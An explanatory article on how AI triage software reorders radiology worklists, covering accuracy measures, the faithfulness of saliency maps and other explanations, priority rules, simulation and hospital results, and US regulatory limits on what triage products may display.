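# Explaining AI-prioritised worklists to clinicians who review medical images

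## How AI reorders a reading list and what its explanations stand in for

A worklist is the list of imaging studies waiting for a clinician to read them. In a hospital that clinician is usually a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images, and the list mixes X-rays, computed tomography (CT) scans and other examinations from many departments. A few of these studies show conditions that need immediate treatment. Triage software analyses each study when it arrives and flags those that look urgent or moves them up the list. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first such product in 2018, for strokes in which a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Bleeding inside the skull and collapsed lung are also typical targets, according to Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*.

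Some products also mark the image. A saliency map, or heat map, is a coloured overlay that estimates how much each region influenced the software's output. A bounding box is a rectangle around a suspected abnormality, and a segmentation outlines the abnormality pixel by pixel. The mark may show all or part of the reason the case moved up, or it may come from a different program, but a radiologist will naturally take it as the reason. Most experiments on these marks had clinicians read single images rather than work through a reordered list, so they provide only indirect evidence about worklists.

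### One head CT, from scanner to report

*Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) describes a triage system that ran from January to March 2017 at Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania. One patient was an 88-year-old woman who took a blood thinner and had been in an altered mental state for a week. Her physician first suspected a sedative and, when withholding it did not help, ordered an outpatient head CT with the priority "routine".

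At Geisinger, the ordering physician marks each examination as "stat" or "routine", and emergency department examinations are stat by default. A rule-based program puts stat examinations at the top of the worklist, ordered by time, and radiologists read from the top down. Without the AI software, the woman's scan would have waited among the routine cases.

After a scan, the images go to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS). During the trial, a data pipeline also sent every routine head CT taken without contrast dye to a separate server. Software there converted each scan to a standard 24 slices of 256 by 256 pixels and scaled the brightness to the narrow range in which blood stands out. Four neural networks then processed the scan. A neural network is a program with many numbers that are adjusted as it is trained on examples. These networks had been trained on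 about 37,000 earlier head CTs, each labelled as showing or not showing a haemorrhage according to the radiologist's report. The software averaged the four outputs, and only if the average was above a threshold did it change the scan's priority to stat and update the list. The analysis took 2.3 seconds on average.

People choose the threshold, and the Geisinger team set it where the networks detected 73% of the haemorrhages in 9,499 test scans and wrongly flagged 20% of the scans without one. A lower threshold would have detected more haemorrhages but raised more false alarms. Scans that barely passed the threshold and scans that passed it easily both became "stat", so the label didn't show how far above the threshold a scan had scored.

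The software moved the woman's scan up the reading list, and a radiologist read it within 39 minutes. The radiologist reported bleeding in the left temporal lobe, and her doctors reversed the effect of the blood thinner. The radiologists did not know that software was changing priorities, and the software did not show where in the scan it had detected something. Arbabshirani and colleagues list the missing location as a limitation, especially when the software detects an abnormality and the radiologist sees nothing.

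### First-in, first-out reading and its alternatives

Without triage, radiologists usually read studies in order of arrival (first-in, first-out) and break off only for emergencies. Suppose that five scans are waiting, each takes ten minutes to read, and the fifth shows a haemorrhage. A radiologist reading in order of arrival opens the fifth scan after 40 minutes. If software moves it to the top, the radiologist opens it immediately and the other four patients each wait ten minutes longer, so the total waiting time stays the same. Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, expects triage to have almost no effect on radiologists' total working time, because they still read the same number of studies.

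Thompson and colleagues, who work at the FDA, model the change as adding one priority class. Without the software, a list is divided into emergencies, which a physician wants read immediately, and everything else. The software splits the non-emergency cases into flagged and unflagged ones and puts the flagged cases ahead of the unflagged. The model assumes that a radiologist interrupts an unflagged case as soon as a flagged one arrives. Thompson and colleagues concede that some radiologists would rather finish the case they are reading, but many products are designed on the assumption that they will interrupt it.

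Flagged cases also queue behind one another. Ginat (2021), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, measured how long 8,723 head CTs waited between being complete in the archive and first being opened by a radiologist. The software had flagged 1,829 of them, about one in five. At that rate, several flagged cases can be waiting at once, and a haemorrhage that the software misses falls behind all of them. A miss is worse when the whole list is sorted by predicted urgency. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, warn that a critical chest X-ray which the software classifies as normal goes to the end of the list and may wait dangerously long.

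Hospitals and researchers have built the reordering in several ways:

- At an Israeli trauma centre, Kotovich, Twig and colleagues (2023), in *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation*, describe software that sends a notification to the radiologist's workstation when it suspects a haemorrhage.
- In a simulated worklist, *Emergency triage of brain computed tomography via anomaly detection* combined a move up the list with a red label on the case.
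- At Changi General Hospital in Singapore, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, tested software that sorts chest X-rays into four levels, from normal to critical.
- Baruah and Rathore (2026), in *Translating Classifier Scores into Clinical Impact*, drop the levels and order head CTs by a priority score, in their case a calibrated probability of haemorrhage. Calibrated means that among scans with a score of 0.3, about 30% do show a haemorrhage.

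A department may also run several such programs on one list. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) addresses the concern that patients then move down the list if they have an urgent condition for which no program exists.

### How often a flag is right

In the Geisinger trial, the software processed 347 routine scans and moved 94 up the worklist. The radiologists' reports described a haemorrhage in 60 of those 94. Arbabshirani and colleagues give the sensitivity as 70%, which implies about 86 haemorrhages in all. The remaining counts follow by subtraction.

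| | Haemorrhage in the report | No haemorrhage in the report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved up to "stat" | 60 | 34 | 94 |
| Left as "routine" | about 26 | about 227 | 253 |
| Total | about 86 | about 261 | 347 |

Sensitivity is the share of scans with the condition that the software flags (60 of 86, or 70%). Specificity is the share of scans without the condition that it does not flag (227 of 261, or 87%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged scans that have the condition (60 of 94, or 64%).

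PPV is the relevant figure for a radiologist who has just opened a flagged case, and it depends on how common haemorrhage is among the patients scanned. About a quarter of the Geisinger scans showed a haemorrhage. In a clinic where only 5% do, 50 of every 1,000 scans show one. At the same sensitivity and specificity, the software flags 35 of these and about 124 of the other 950. PPV drops to 35 of 159, or 22%, so nearly four in five flags are wrong.

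All of these figures depend on the threshold, but the area under the curve (AUC) does not. AUC is the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen scan with the condition higher than a randomly chosen scan without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Geisinger networks had an AUC of 0.846 on the test scans, meaning they ranked about 85 in 100 such pairs correctly.

The measures also depend on the accuracy of the reference standard, which at Geisinger was the first radiologist's report. A neuroradiologist who did not know the purpose of the study later reviewed the 34 apparent false alarms and found a probable haemorrhage in four. Counting those as correct would raise PPV to 64 of 94, or 68%. Showing the location might have led the first radiologist to these subtle bleeds, but the trial does not establish this.

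### What was found, where it is, and why it comes first

A radiologist who opens a case that software has moved up may want to know what the software found, where the finding is, and why this case comes before the others. The Singapore system's reporting tool shows the first two. For each suspected finding, it displays a tag with the name, a heat map and a probability.

The order of the list comes from a fixed scheme that assigns each of ten findings to a level. Collapsed lung and free air in the abdomen are critical; an enlarged heart, a nodule and fluid around the lung are urgent; and scarring and calcification are non-urgent. The level of the finding decides a case's place, even though the probability on the screen looks like a priority score. An X-ray with a very probable nodule can therefore rank below one with a less certain collapsed lung. A case's place also depends partly on the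 other cases in the list, so no mark on a single image could fully explain it.

The tag is also a suggestion. Sridharan and colleagues report that radiologists removed at least one suggested finding in 492 of 1,054 X-rays, but by then the software's findings had already set each X-ray's place in the list. The study is one of the few in which clinicians saw heat maps while working through a reordered list. However, it introduced the new order and the new reporting tool together, so its large time savings are not evidence of the heat maps' effect.

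Langlotz defines triage as identifying studies likely to have significant findings, and treats abnormality detection, which marks suspicious areas with a heat map or other marker, as a separate application. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) likewise places worklist prioritisation and image analysis at different stages of a nine-stage workflow. Heat maps and boxes are detection outputs, so when a triage product shows one, it marks where a suspicious area is, but the reader may take it as the reason the study was moved up the list.

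### Surrogate explanations

A surrogate explanation is an output that software presents as the reason for a decision, and that stands in for the model's computation without reproducing it. Some substitution is unavoidable. Each Geisinger network passed about 1.6 million pixel values through seven main layers of arithmetic, and a printout of that arithmetic would not help anyone. How the substitute relates to the computation matters, and it differs from one kind of mark to another.

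After the classifier has scored an image, a second procedure produces the saliency map by estimating how the score depends on each region, for instance by covering parts of the image and recording how far the score falls. The map is an approximation that leaves out how regions affect the score in combination. It also does not show whether a bright region mattered because of its density, its shape or a letter that a technician placed there. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes a method called LIME, which hides various parts of the image, records the classifier's responses and fits a simpler "surrogate model" to them. LIME's explanation describes this simpler model in place of the classifier.

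A bounding box can relate to a scan's priority in two ways. In one design, a detection network proposes boxes, each with a confidence value, and the software uses the highest confidence in the scan as the priority score. The box with the highest confidence therefore sets the priority, and without it the case would move down the list. In the other design, one network scores the whole scan to set the priority, and a second network, trained separately on abnormalities that experts have outlined, draws the box. That box shows only where the second network found something. The two networks may agree on a large haemorrhage but disagree on a faint one, which is when the radiologist most needs help. Both designs can look identical on screen, and the same applies to segmentations.

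Baruah and Rathore's system is closer to the first design. Its networks score individual slices of a head CT, and the software combines these scores into one for the examination. Pointing the radiologist to the highest-scoring slice would therefore identify something that actually contributed to the priority, but it would not explain why the network scored something in that slice as blood.

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2020) compared eight saliency methods with networks built for localisation. The saliency methods located abnormalities less well, and each failed at least one of the study's tests, so the study recommends detection or segmentation models when location is the aim. This is sound advice for locating an abnormality, but a more accurate box from a second network adds no information about why the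 first network flagged the image.

### Faithfulness and localisation accuracy

Two standards apply to these marks. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful saliency map as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Localisation accuracy is the degree to which the explanation coincides with the abnormality as experts mark it.

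A saliency map can have high localisation accuracy and still be unfaithful to the classifier it explains, as the example of collapsed lung shows. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays of the condition also show a drain, and some classifiers have learned to rely on it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) calls such a cue a shortcut, meaning an artefact that happens to occur with the diagnosis in the training data. Suppose that the saliency map of such a classifier highlights the pocket of air beside the lung. The map matches a radiologist's outline, so its localisation accuracy is high. But erasing the drain from the image makes the score drop sharply, while erasing the air barely changes it. The map is therefore unfaithful, and a clinician could not tell this by looking at it. On a worklist, the classifier would move up patients who are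 already being treated with a drain and leave patients with an untreated collapsed lung where they were.

A saliency map that scores badly on localisation may still be faithful to the classifier. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), for example, includes maps that highlight a chest tube. If these maps are faithful, they are a useful warning that the classifier relies on the tube.

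Classifiers draw on evidence outside the organ in question. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers for five chest conditions on a large set of X-rays and then blacked out parts of the images. For every condition, classifiers trained on whole images did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. Part of this is legitimate, since an enlarged heart lies outside the lungs and fluid can collect at their edge. The result is harder to justify for pneumonia, which classifiers still detected with an AUC of at least 0.74 when trained and tested on images with a whole rectangle around the lungs removed. An explanatory map that marked only the lungs would look sensible to a radiologist but could leave out much of what produced the score.

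Developers can even improve a heat map's placement without making it more faithful to the model. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish three types of brain tumour on magnetic resonance images. Earlier work on the same images had shown that information outside the tumour, such as the choice of slice, can reveal its type. They added a training objective that rewards consistent heat maps when an image is flipped or cropped. The brightest point of the map then fell inside the tumour in 36% of images, up from 27%. Of three tests of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The study used one dataset and one training seed, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they are enough to show that better placement does not guarantee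 greater faithfulness.

Intersection over union (IoU) and the Dice score both measure localisation accuracy. Suppose a radiologist's outline of a haemorrhage covers 100 pixels, the software's segmentation covers 80, and the two share 60. IoU divides the shared area by the total area covered, which gives 60/120, or 0.5. Dice divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas, which gives 120/180, or 0.67. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and each can be calculated from the other. Dice is higher for any partial overlap, so a Dice score from one study and an IoU from another must be converted to the same measure before they are compared.

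Hit rate is a cruder measure. It is the share of images in which the brightest point of the map lands on the abnormality, and researchers obtain it from a test called the pointing game. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) tested one common saliency method on cancers in mammograms and found a hit rate of 58% in non-dense breasts and 44% in dense breasts, counting any peak within 5 mm of the lesion as a hit. A hit rate means little without its chance level. If the lesion and its margin cover 4% of the breast, a point placed at random in the breast hits 4% of the time.

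None of these measures involves the model. Jaheen therefore added a check that filled in the lesion with surrounding tissue, did the same to similar patches elsewhere, and compared how far the classifier's score fell in each case. The difference was smaller in dense breasts, so the classifiers relied less on the cancer there, and some of the poorer maps may have reflected that correctly.

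## Explaining why one case comes before another

A case's place in the worklist depends partly on the other cases in it, so even a perfectly faithful saliency map would leave out the rule for ordering cases based on the software's outputs. That rule is often short enough to display beside the case, but it varies between products and departments.

### Rules for building the order

The simplest rule puts cases flagged for one finding first and otherwise keeps the order of arrival. A hospital that adds more AI programs has to decide how to combine their flags, and there is no standard method. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* models two options. In a priority protocol, a flag from any program puts the case into a single urgent group. In a hierarchical protocol, the department ranks the conditions by how fast they need treatment, and cases flagged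 for the top condition go first. A scan flagged for two conditions is placed according to the higher-ranked one.

In simulations of brain imaging, the hierarchical protocol saved more time for patients with a blocked artery, the top-ranked condition, and slightly less for patients with a subdural haemorrhage (bleeding beneath the brain's outer covering). Patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) waited much longer under both protocols because the simulated department had no program to detect it. A few moved up the list because the program for subdural bleeding wrongly flagged their scans. An explanation of such a flag would give the wrong condition, although the patient did need an early reading.

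Other systems sort cases into urgency classes. The Singapore system uses a fixed table that gives each finding a level. The networks in *Automated Triaging of Adult Chest Radiographs with Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Annarumma, Withey and colleagues, 2019) instead learned to predict the level from the X-ray alone. To provide the training levels, a text-processing program sorted old radiology reports into critical, urgent, non-urgent and normal. These networks output a level without naming a finding, so there is less to show the radiologist.

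A continuous score gives each case its own number. Baruah and Rathore's probability of haemorrhage works well when the list has one target. With several targets, probability alone would put a near-certain minor finding ahead of a possible emergency, so the score also needs a weight for urgency:

priority = probability of the finding × urgency weight

If the weight represents the harm that each minute of delay does to a patient with the finding, the product is the expected harm per minute of waiting. When all cases take equally long to read, reading the cases with the highest product first minimises the total expected harm.

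The rule can also include waiting time, so that low-priority cases don't wait indefinitely. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can assist in triaging abnormal chest x-rays* reports that in Annarumma and colleagues' simulated queue, the place of a critical or urgent X-ray depended on its predicted level and on how long the other X-rays had already waited.

### A possible collapsed lung and a probable nodule

Suppose two chest X-rays are waiting. Case A has a 0.60 probability of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and the department gives that finding a weight of 10. Case B has a 0.95 probability of a nodule, which has a weight of 3. Multiplying probability by weight gives a priority of 6.0 for A and 2.85 for B, so A comes first.

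A comes before B because of the weights, which neither heat map shows. A radiologist who judged by the maps would expect B to come first, because its map has a compact bright spot over a round nodule, while A's has a faint band along the edge of the lung. But even a nodule probability of 1.00 would give B a score of only 3.0, which is not enough to move it ahead of A. A would fall behind B only if its own probability dropped below 0.285.

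Other rules can put the same two cases in a different order. In the table, both probabilities are assumed to be high enough to raise a flag.

| Rule | Which case comes first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Flag for collapsed lung only | A | Only A has a flag |
| Flags for both findings, one urgent group | Whichever arrived first | Both have a flag |
| Urgency classes | A | Collapsed lung is critical, a nodule is urgent |
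| Probability alone | B | 0.95 against 0.60 |
| Probability × weight | A | 6.0 against 2.85 |
| Probability × weight, plus 0.05 for each minute waited | A, unless B arrived more than 63 minutes earlier | 63 minutes of waiting make up the 3.15-point difference |

The heat maps would be the same in every row. Under the last rule, both cases gain points at the same rate while they wait, so they never swap places. The added points only help keep newer arrivals from moving ahead of an older case.

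### What a reason line would add

A short line of text beside each case could give the finding, its urgency class, the score and the waiting time. For A it might read "Possible collapsed lung, critical, 0.60 × 10 = 6.0, waiting 12 minutes", and for B "Probable nodule, urgent, 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, waiting 20 minutes". A radiologist who thinks B should come first can then check whether the software's figure of 0.60 is too high for A's image or the weight of 3 is too low for nodules, which the department would need to correct by changing its policy.

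The line is also more faithful than a heat map in one respect, because it reproduces the final step of the calculation exactly instead of approximating it. But it doesn't explain where the 0.60 came from, which is the only part of the ordering that a heat map addresses.

Multiplying by a weight makes sense only if the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose only 20% of the X-rays the software scores 0.60 really show a collapsed lung. A's priority should then be 2.0, which is below B's, so the order would be wrong even though the arithmetic in the reason line looked convincing.

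Researchers outside medicine have studied how to explain rankings. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), a survey of document search, distinguishes three kinds of explanation. A pointwise explanation covers why one item received its score. A pairwise explanation covers why one item ranks above another, and a listwise explanation covers the top of the ranking as a whole. A heat map is at best a pointwise explanation, so it does not show why one case comes before another.

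*Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (2018) argues that pointwise explanations account for an item's score but not its rank. It also considers pairwise comparisons insufficient, and proposes listwise explanations. *Valid Explanations for Learning to Rank Models* (2020) explains document rankings using the ranking model's probabilities that one document belongs above another, without access to the model's internals.

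The question closest to the radiologist's is "Why is item A ranked higher than item B?", which Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues ask about recommendations in *Why This, Not That?* (2026). Their method searches a user's history for the items that contributed to the relative ranking of A and B. They argue that a good answer must be based on how the recommendation algorithm works, and that much recent work on explanations has moved away from this.

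All four works concern documents, news or recommendations, and none tested its explanations on clinicians. A worklist with an explicit formula is easier to explain than most of the rankings they cover, because each case is scored separately and two cases can be compared by subtraction. A leads B by 3.15 points, and A's rank is one more than the number of cases with a higher score. For these lists, comparing a case with the next one would probably be enough. A network that learned urgency levels directly has no such formula, so explaining its order would need methods like those above.

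### When most flags are wrong

A reason line can state the rule accurately even when the flag is a false alarm. If 2% of 1,000 scans show the condition, software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would correctly flag 18 of those 20 scans and wrongly flag 98 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 116 flags, or 15.5%, would be correct.

In practice, the share of flags that are right varies widely. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) covers software for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, at a Chicago hospital where 15% of the relevant scans showed one. The software was about as accurate as in the example, but the higher prevalence implies that about 61% of its flags were right. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, a study of stomach tissue samples in Wales,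 software flagged all 40 cancers among 848 cases and raised 23 false cancer alerts. Although cancer was fairly rare there, most flags were right because the rate of false alerts was low. The table adds two settings from Baltruschat and colleagues' chest X-ray study.

| Setting | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 2% | 90% | 90% | 15.5% |
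| Collapsed lung, few false alarms | 3.8% | 82% | 95% | about 40% |
| Collapsed lung, few misses | 3.8% | 95% | 80% | about 16% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 15% | 90.6% | 89.9% | about 61% |
| Stomach cancer | 4.7% | 100% | 97% | about 63% |

At 2% prevalence, reviewers will most often use an explanation to reject a flag. If checking a flag takes two minutes without an explanation and 30 seconds with a good one, explanations save 147 minutes on the 98 false flags and 27 minutes on the 18 true ones. The radiologist still has to read the rest of each scan, so the saving applies only to checking the flagged finding.

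To reject a flag quickly, the reviewer needs to know which finding the software suspects and where. If the flag reads "possible collapsed lung, left apex", a radiologist can look at the top of the left lung and decide. A heat map without a named finding is harder to refute. If it highlights a rib, a skin fold or a tube, the radiologist has to guess which abnormality the software suspects before ruling it out.

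Quick checking can also increase the number of missed patients. The software had already missed two, so if quick checking leads a reviewer to dismiss two of the 18 true flags, that number doubles. An explanation that makes every flag look doubtful would save time on the false ones but lead reviewers to dismiss some of the true ones. Designers should test explanations on both kinds of flag, in roughly the proportions that the department will see. A reason line could also state how often such flags have been right locally, such as "about one in six of these flags is right".

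### What happened to missed cases in the Hamburg simulation

Baltruschat and colleagues modelled the chest X-ray worklist of the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf. They used the timestamps of 1,408 examinations to work out how quickly X-rays arrived and how quickly radiologists finished reports, including pauses and phone calls. A radiologist annotated 600 X-rays to establish how common each of eight findings was. Two experienced radiologists ranked the findings by urgency, placing collapsed lung first, then congestion and fluid around the lung, and masses and foreign objects last.

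The simulation covered 11,000 days and about a million X-rays. It assigned findings to each X-ray at the rates seen in the hospital, then used the error rates of real neural networks to decide which findings the software detected. The software placed each X-ray behind those of equal or higher urgency, and a virtual radiologist read from the top of the list.

The researchers tried two thresholds. The first kept false alarms at 5% for every finding and detected 82% of collapsed lungs. The second kept misses at 5%, which raised false alarms to 20% for collapsed lung and 72% for masses. In a third run, they used the first threshold again but added a cap on waiting time, moving any X-ray that exceeded it to the top of the list. They also simulated perfect software. The table gives the average and longest times to a finished report, in minutes.

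| Finding | Order of arrival | Few false alarms | Few misses | Few false alarms, with cap | Perfect software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 80.1 / 890 | 35.6 / 1,178 | 36.7 / 1,293 | 38.5 / 979 | 30.3 / 320 |
| Congestion | 80.5 / 916 | 45.3 / 2,018 | 50.3 / 1,877 | 47.8 / 1,357 | 35.2 / 510 |
| Fluid around the lung | 80.5 / 932 | 54.6 / 2,144 | 63.5 / 2,120 | 53.2 / 1,357 | 45.4 / 1,016 |
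| Mass | 81.0 / 902 | 64.3 / 1,556 | 71.3 / 1,729 | 63.4 / 1,320 | 52.8 / 1,301 |
| Normal | 80.2 / 940 | 113.9 / 2,093 | 101.8 / 2,094 | 114.4 / 1,412 | 131.5 / 2,087 |

Reordering the worklist more than halved the average time for a collapsed lung, from 80 to 36 minutes, but the longest time rose from about 15 hours to almost 20. Perfect software would have cut the longest time to about five hours, so the software's errors account for the increase. For masses, even perfect software raised the longest time, from about 15 hours to almost 22, because cases of greater urgency kept arriving and moving ahead of them.

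A missed collapsed lung doesn't always go to the end of the list, because the software may flag another finding on the same X-ray. The average times support this. If the detected cases took at least 30.3 minutes on average, as with perfect software, the missed 18% took at most about 60 minutes on average, which is still faster than reading in order of arrival. The danger is in the few cases where the software misses everything important.

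The threshold with fewer misses did not shorten the longest time for a collapsed lung. About 38,000 of the million X-rays showed one, so a 5% miss rate still left around 1,900 missed cases, and the maximum is the time for the slowest of these. The extra false alarms also put more X-rays ahead of the missed cases.

The cap was more effective. It reduced the longest time for a collapsed lung from 1,178 to 979 minutes and added only three minutes to the average. These figures only partly support Baltruschat and colleagues' conclusion that the cap solves the problem of missed cases. The longest times were still 10% longer for a collapsed lung and almost 50% longer for congestion than when X-rays were read in order of arrival. The researchers also point out that too short a cap would send nearly every X-ray to the top.

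A cap on waiting time makes a reason line more necessary. An X-ray that reaches the top because it has waited too long may have no suspected finding, and a radiologist who opens it expecting an emergency could waste time looking for one. A reason line such as "Moved up after reaching the waiting limit" would prevent this, and an image overlay could not convey that reason.

The ranking ignores severity, so a small amount of fluid is ranked ahead of a large area of airless lung that may be more dangerous. The networks were trained mainly on images from outpatients, while most of the hospital's patients were inpatients. Baltruschat and colleagues expect lower accuracy in practice.

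### Time savings in earlier studies and in hospitals

The evidence on time to report covers only the effect of reordering the worklist. None of the studies below compared a worklist that showed reasons for its order with the same worklist without them.

Annarumma and colleagues trained their system on about 470,000 chest X-rays and simulated its effect on 15,887 others. In the simulation, the average reporting delay fell from the hospital's historical 11.2 days to 2.7 for critical X-rays, and from 7.6 days to 4.1 for urgent ones. Delays could fall this much because the hospital had a backlog. In Hamburg, by contrast, the average X-ray had a report within 80 minutes.

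Of the X-rays that Annarumma and colleagues' system classified as normal, 73% were normal, so more than a quarter of those it would have left at the back of the queue were abnormal. AuntMinnieEurope shows one of them, with an area of consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) hidden behind the heart. Some apparent errors were errors in the original reports. Reviewers re-examined five critical and 95 urgent X-rays that the system seemed to have misclassified, and judged four of the critical and 36 of the urgent ones to be normal, according to HealthManagement's *real time triaging of adult chest radiographs*.

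Nam and colleagues tested software that detects ten findings, with radiologists reading the X-rays. *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging* (Chang and Makary, 2024) gives the time to report critical X-rays as about 11 minutes (641 seconds) with the reordered list and 56 minutes (3,371 seconds) without it. For urgent X-rays, the time fell only from 35 to 31 minutes. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance* reports that normal X-rays took longer, 54 minutes instead of 47. The same review gives the radiologists' accuracy on critical X-rays as 29% without the software and 71% with it. The software therefore also helped them interpret the images, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the order.

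Results from hospitals conflict. For pulmonary embolism, Thompson and colleagues' Chicago study cites one hospital that saved a statistically significant 12 minutes per report and another where a seven-minute saving could easily have been chance. For emboli that radiologists find on scans taken for other reasons, one hospital's median time to report fell from more than five days to about two and a half hours, while another hospital had no significant change.

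The Chicago study compared 4,694 scans from before the hospital installed the software with 6,558 from afterwards. During working hours, the average time to report an embolism fell by 22.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 38.6), from 68.9 to 46.7. On nights, weekends and holidays it fell by 2.8 minutes, which was not statistically significant. The study's explanation is that reordering helps only when there is a queue, and scans arrived more slowly outside working hours. A queueing model based on the hospital's workload predicted reductions of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes for the two periods. In the same model, adding a fourth radiologist during working hours almost eliminated the benefit.

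The researchers excluded 5,327 of 16,579 scans because the recorded completion time, which staff enter by hand, was later than the time of the report. They did this for both periods, so the comparison is probably fair, but losing about a third of the scans makes the exact saving less certain.

How software signals urgency also seems to matter. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies by Momin and colleagues, in which software that reordered the list cut turnaround time by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for software that only displayed a notification. A notification works only if the radiologist reacts to it, but a reordered list takes effect as soon as the radiologist opens the next case, so radiologists may follow the new order without asking for a reason.

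Sridharan and colleagues in Singapore reported the largest recent time savings. The median time from the start of a reading session to a finished report fell from 563 to 19 minutes for critical X-rays and from 672 to 64 minutes for normal ones. Reordering alone would have delayed the normal X-rays, so most of the saving must have come from the reporting tool and other changes between the sessions. The 45-minute gap between critical and normal X-rays in the second session is a better indication of what reordering achieved, though it is also uncertain because the study included only 28 critical X-rays.

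## What triage software may show under US and European rules

Triage software sold in the United States may alert a radiologist that a scan looks urgent, but it is not allowed to show where the problem is. European law has no such restriction. The European Union's AI Act will require manufacturers to give clinicians enough information to interpret the software's output, but it does not specify what form that information must take.

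### The US definition of triage software

The US rule is section 892.2080 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FDA created it for the stroke software it authorised in 2018, a product called ContaCT from the company Viz.ai. The text appears in FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020). It defines triage software as software that analyses images and notifies clinicians when a time-sensitive study is ready for review, within three limits:

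- The software does not mark the original image or point the user to a particular place in it.
- It does not remove cases from the reading queue.
- It runs in parallel with standard care, which remains the default for every case.

These limits are part of the definition of the triage class. A product that draws a box around a haemorrhage is legal, but it falls outside that class, so its manufacturer needs clearance under another class with different evidence requirements.

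The second limit still allows flagged cases to move ahead of unflagged ones. The FDA lists the resulting delay to unflagged cases among the risks of triage software, along with missed findings and using a triage result to aid diagnosis.

The FDA's *Product Classification* entry for time-sensitive triage software rules out any information from the image analysis other than triage and notification. This would exclude marks on a copy of the image, even though the words "original image" might seem to allow them. It also affects the reason line described in the previous section. The table shows how the rule seems to apply to each item. The first three rows match products that the FDA has cleared, and the others are inferences from the wording.

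| Item on screen | Allowed in triage software? |
|---|---|
| Flag | Yes |
| Name of the suspected finding | Yes |
| Small preview image without marks | Yes |
| Waiting time, or "moved up after reaching the waiting limit" | Probably, because it does not come from the image analysis |
| Probability or priority score | Doubtful, because it is further information from the image analysis |
| Location in words, such as "left apex" | Probably not, because it directs attention to a location |
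| Heat map, bounding box or segmentation | No |

A US version of the reason line could therefore read "Possible collapsed lung, critical, waiting 12 minutes". It would leave out the location and possibly the 0.60 probability.

### Detection and diagnosis software

Three other classes cover software that helps with the reading itself. Detection software, which the regulations call a medical image analyser, may mark suspicious areas. The order in the Federal Register (2020) that created this class excludes triage from the software's intended use. A commenter asked whether the class covered software that suggests a sequence for the worklist, and the FDA answered that such software probably belonged in the triage class.

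Diagnostic software describes a lesion that someone has already identified, for example by estimating how suspicious it is for cancer. The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, lists the evidence requirements for this software in *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software* created a fourth class, which combines detection and diagnosis.

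| Class | Section | What it does with the image | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 892.2060 | Characterises a lesion | Readers perform better with it |
| Detection | 892.2070 | Marks suspicious areas | Readers perform better with it |
| Triage | 892.2080 | Flags the study, without marks | Triage is effective, for example through earlier review |
| Detection and diagnosis | 892.2090 | Marks and characterises | Readers detect or diagnose better with it |

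A manufacturer of triage software can meet the evidence requirement by running the software on stored scans and measuring its accuracy and speed, without having a radiologist look at the output. A manufacturer of detection software must show that the software helps clinicians read more accurately. This usually takes a reader study, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images with and without the software's marks. Such studies are slow and expensive.

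### What cleared products display

The simplest display is a word in a column. CureMetrix's cmTriage, which the FDA cleared in 2019, analyses screening mammograms and writes either "Suspicious" or nothing beside each examination in the worklist. Radiologists can sort by that column if their system allows it. The software looks for suspicious regions but gives radiologists only the flag, according to the copy of the FDA file published by Innolitics, a consultancy. At one setting, it flagged 6.4% of mammograms, after adjustment to a screening population, and detected 84.4% of cancers. If five in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, about one flag in 15 is correct at that setting.

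BriefCase-Triage, from the Israeli company Aidoc, shows a little more. The version that the FDA cleared in February 2025 looks for pulmonary embolism on scans taken for other reasons. When it suspects one, a notification shows a compressed, low-quality greyscale image, captioned "not for diagnostic use, for prioritization only". The image has no marks on it. A later version, cleared in January 2026, uses the same kind of preview. A CT scan consists of many slices, so a preview of the slice with the suspected clot would hint at the clot's location even without a mark.

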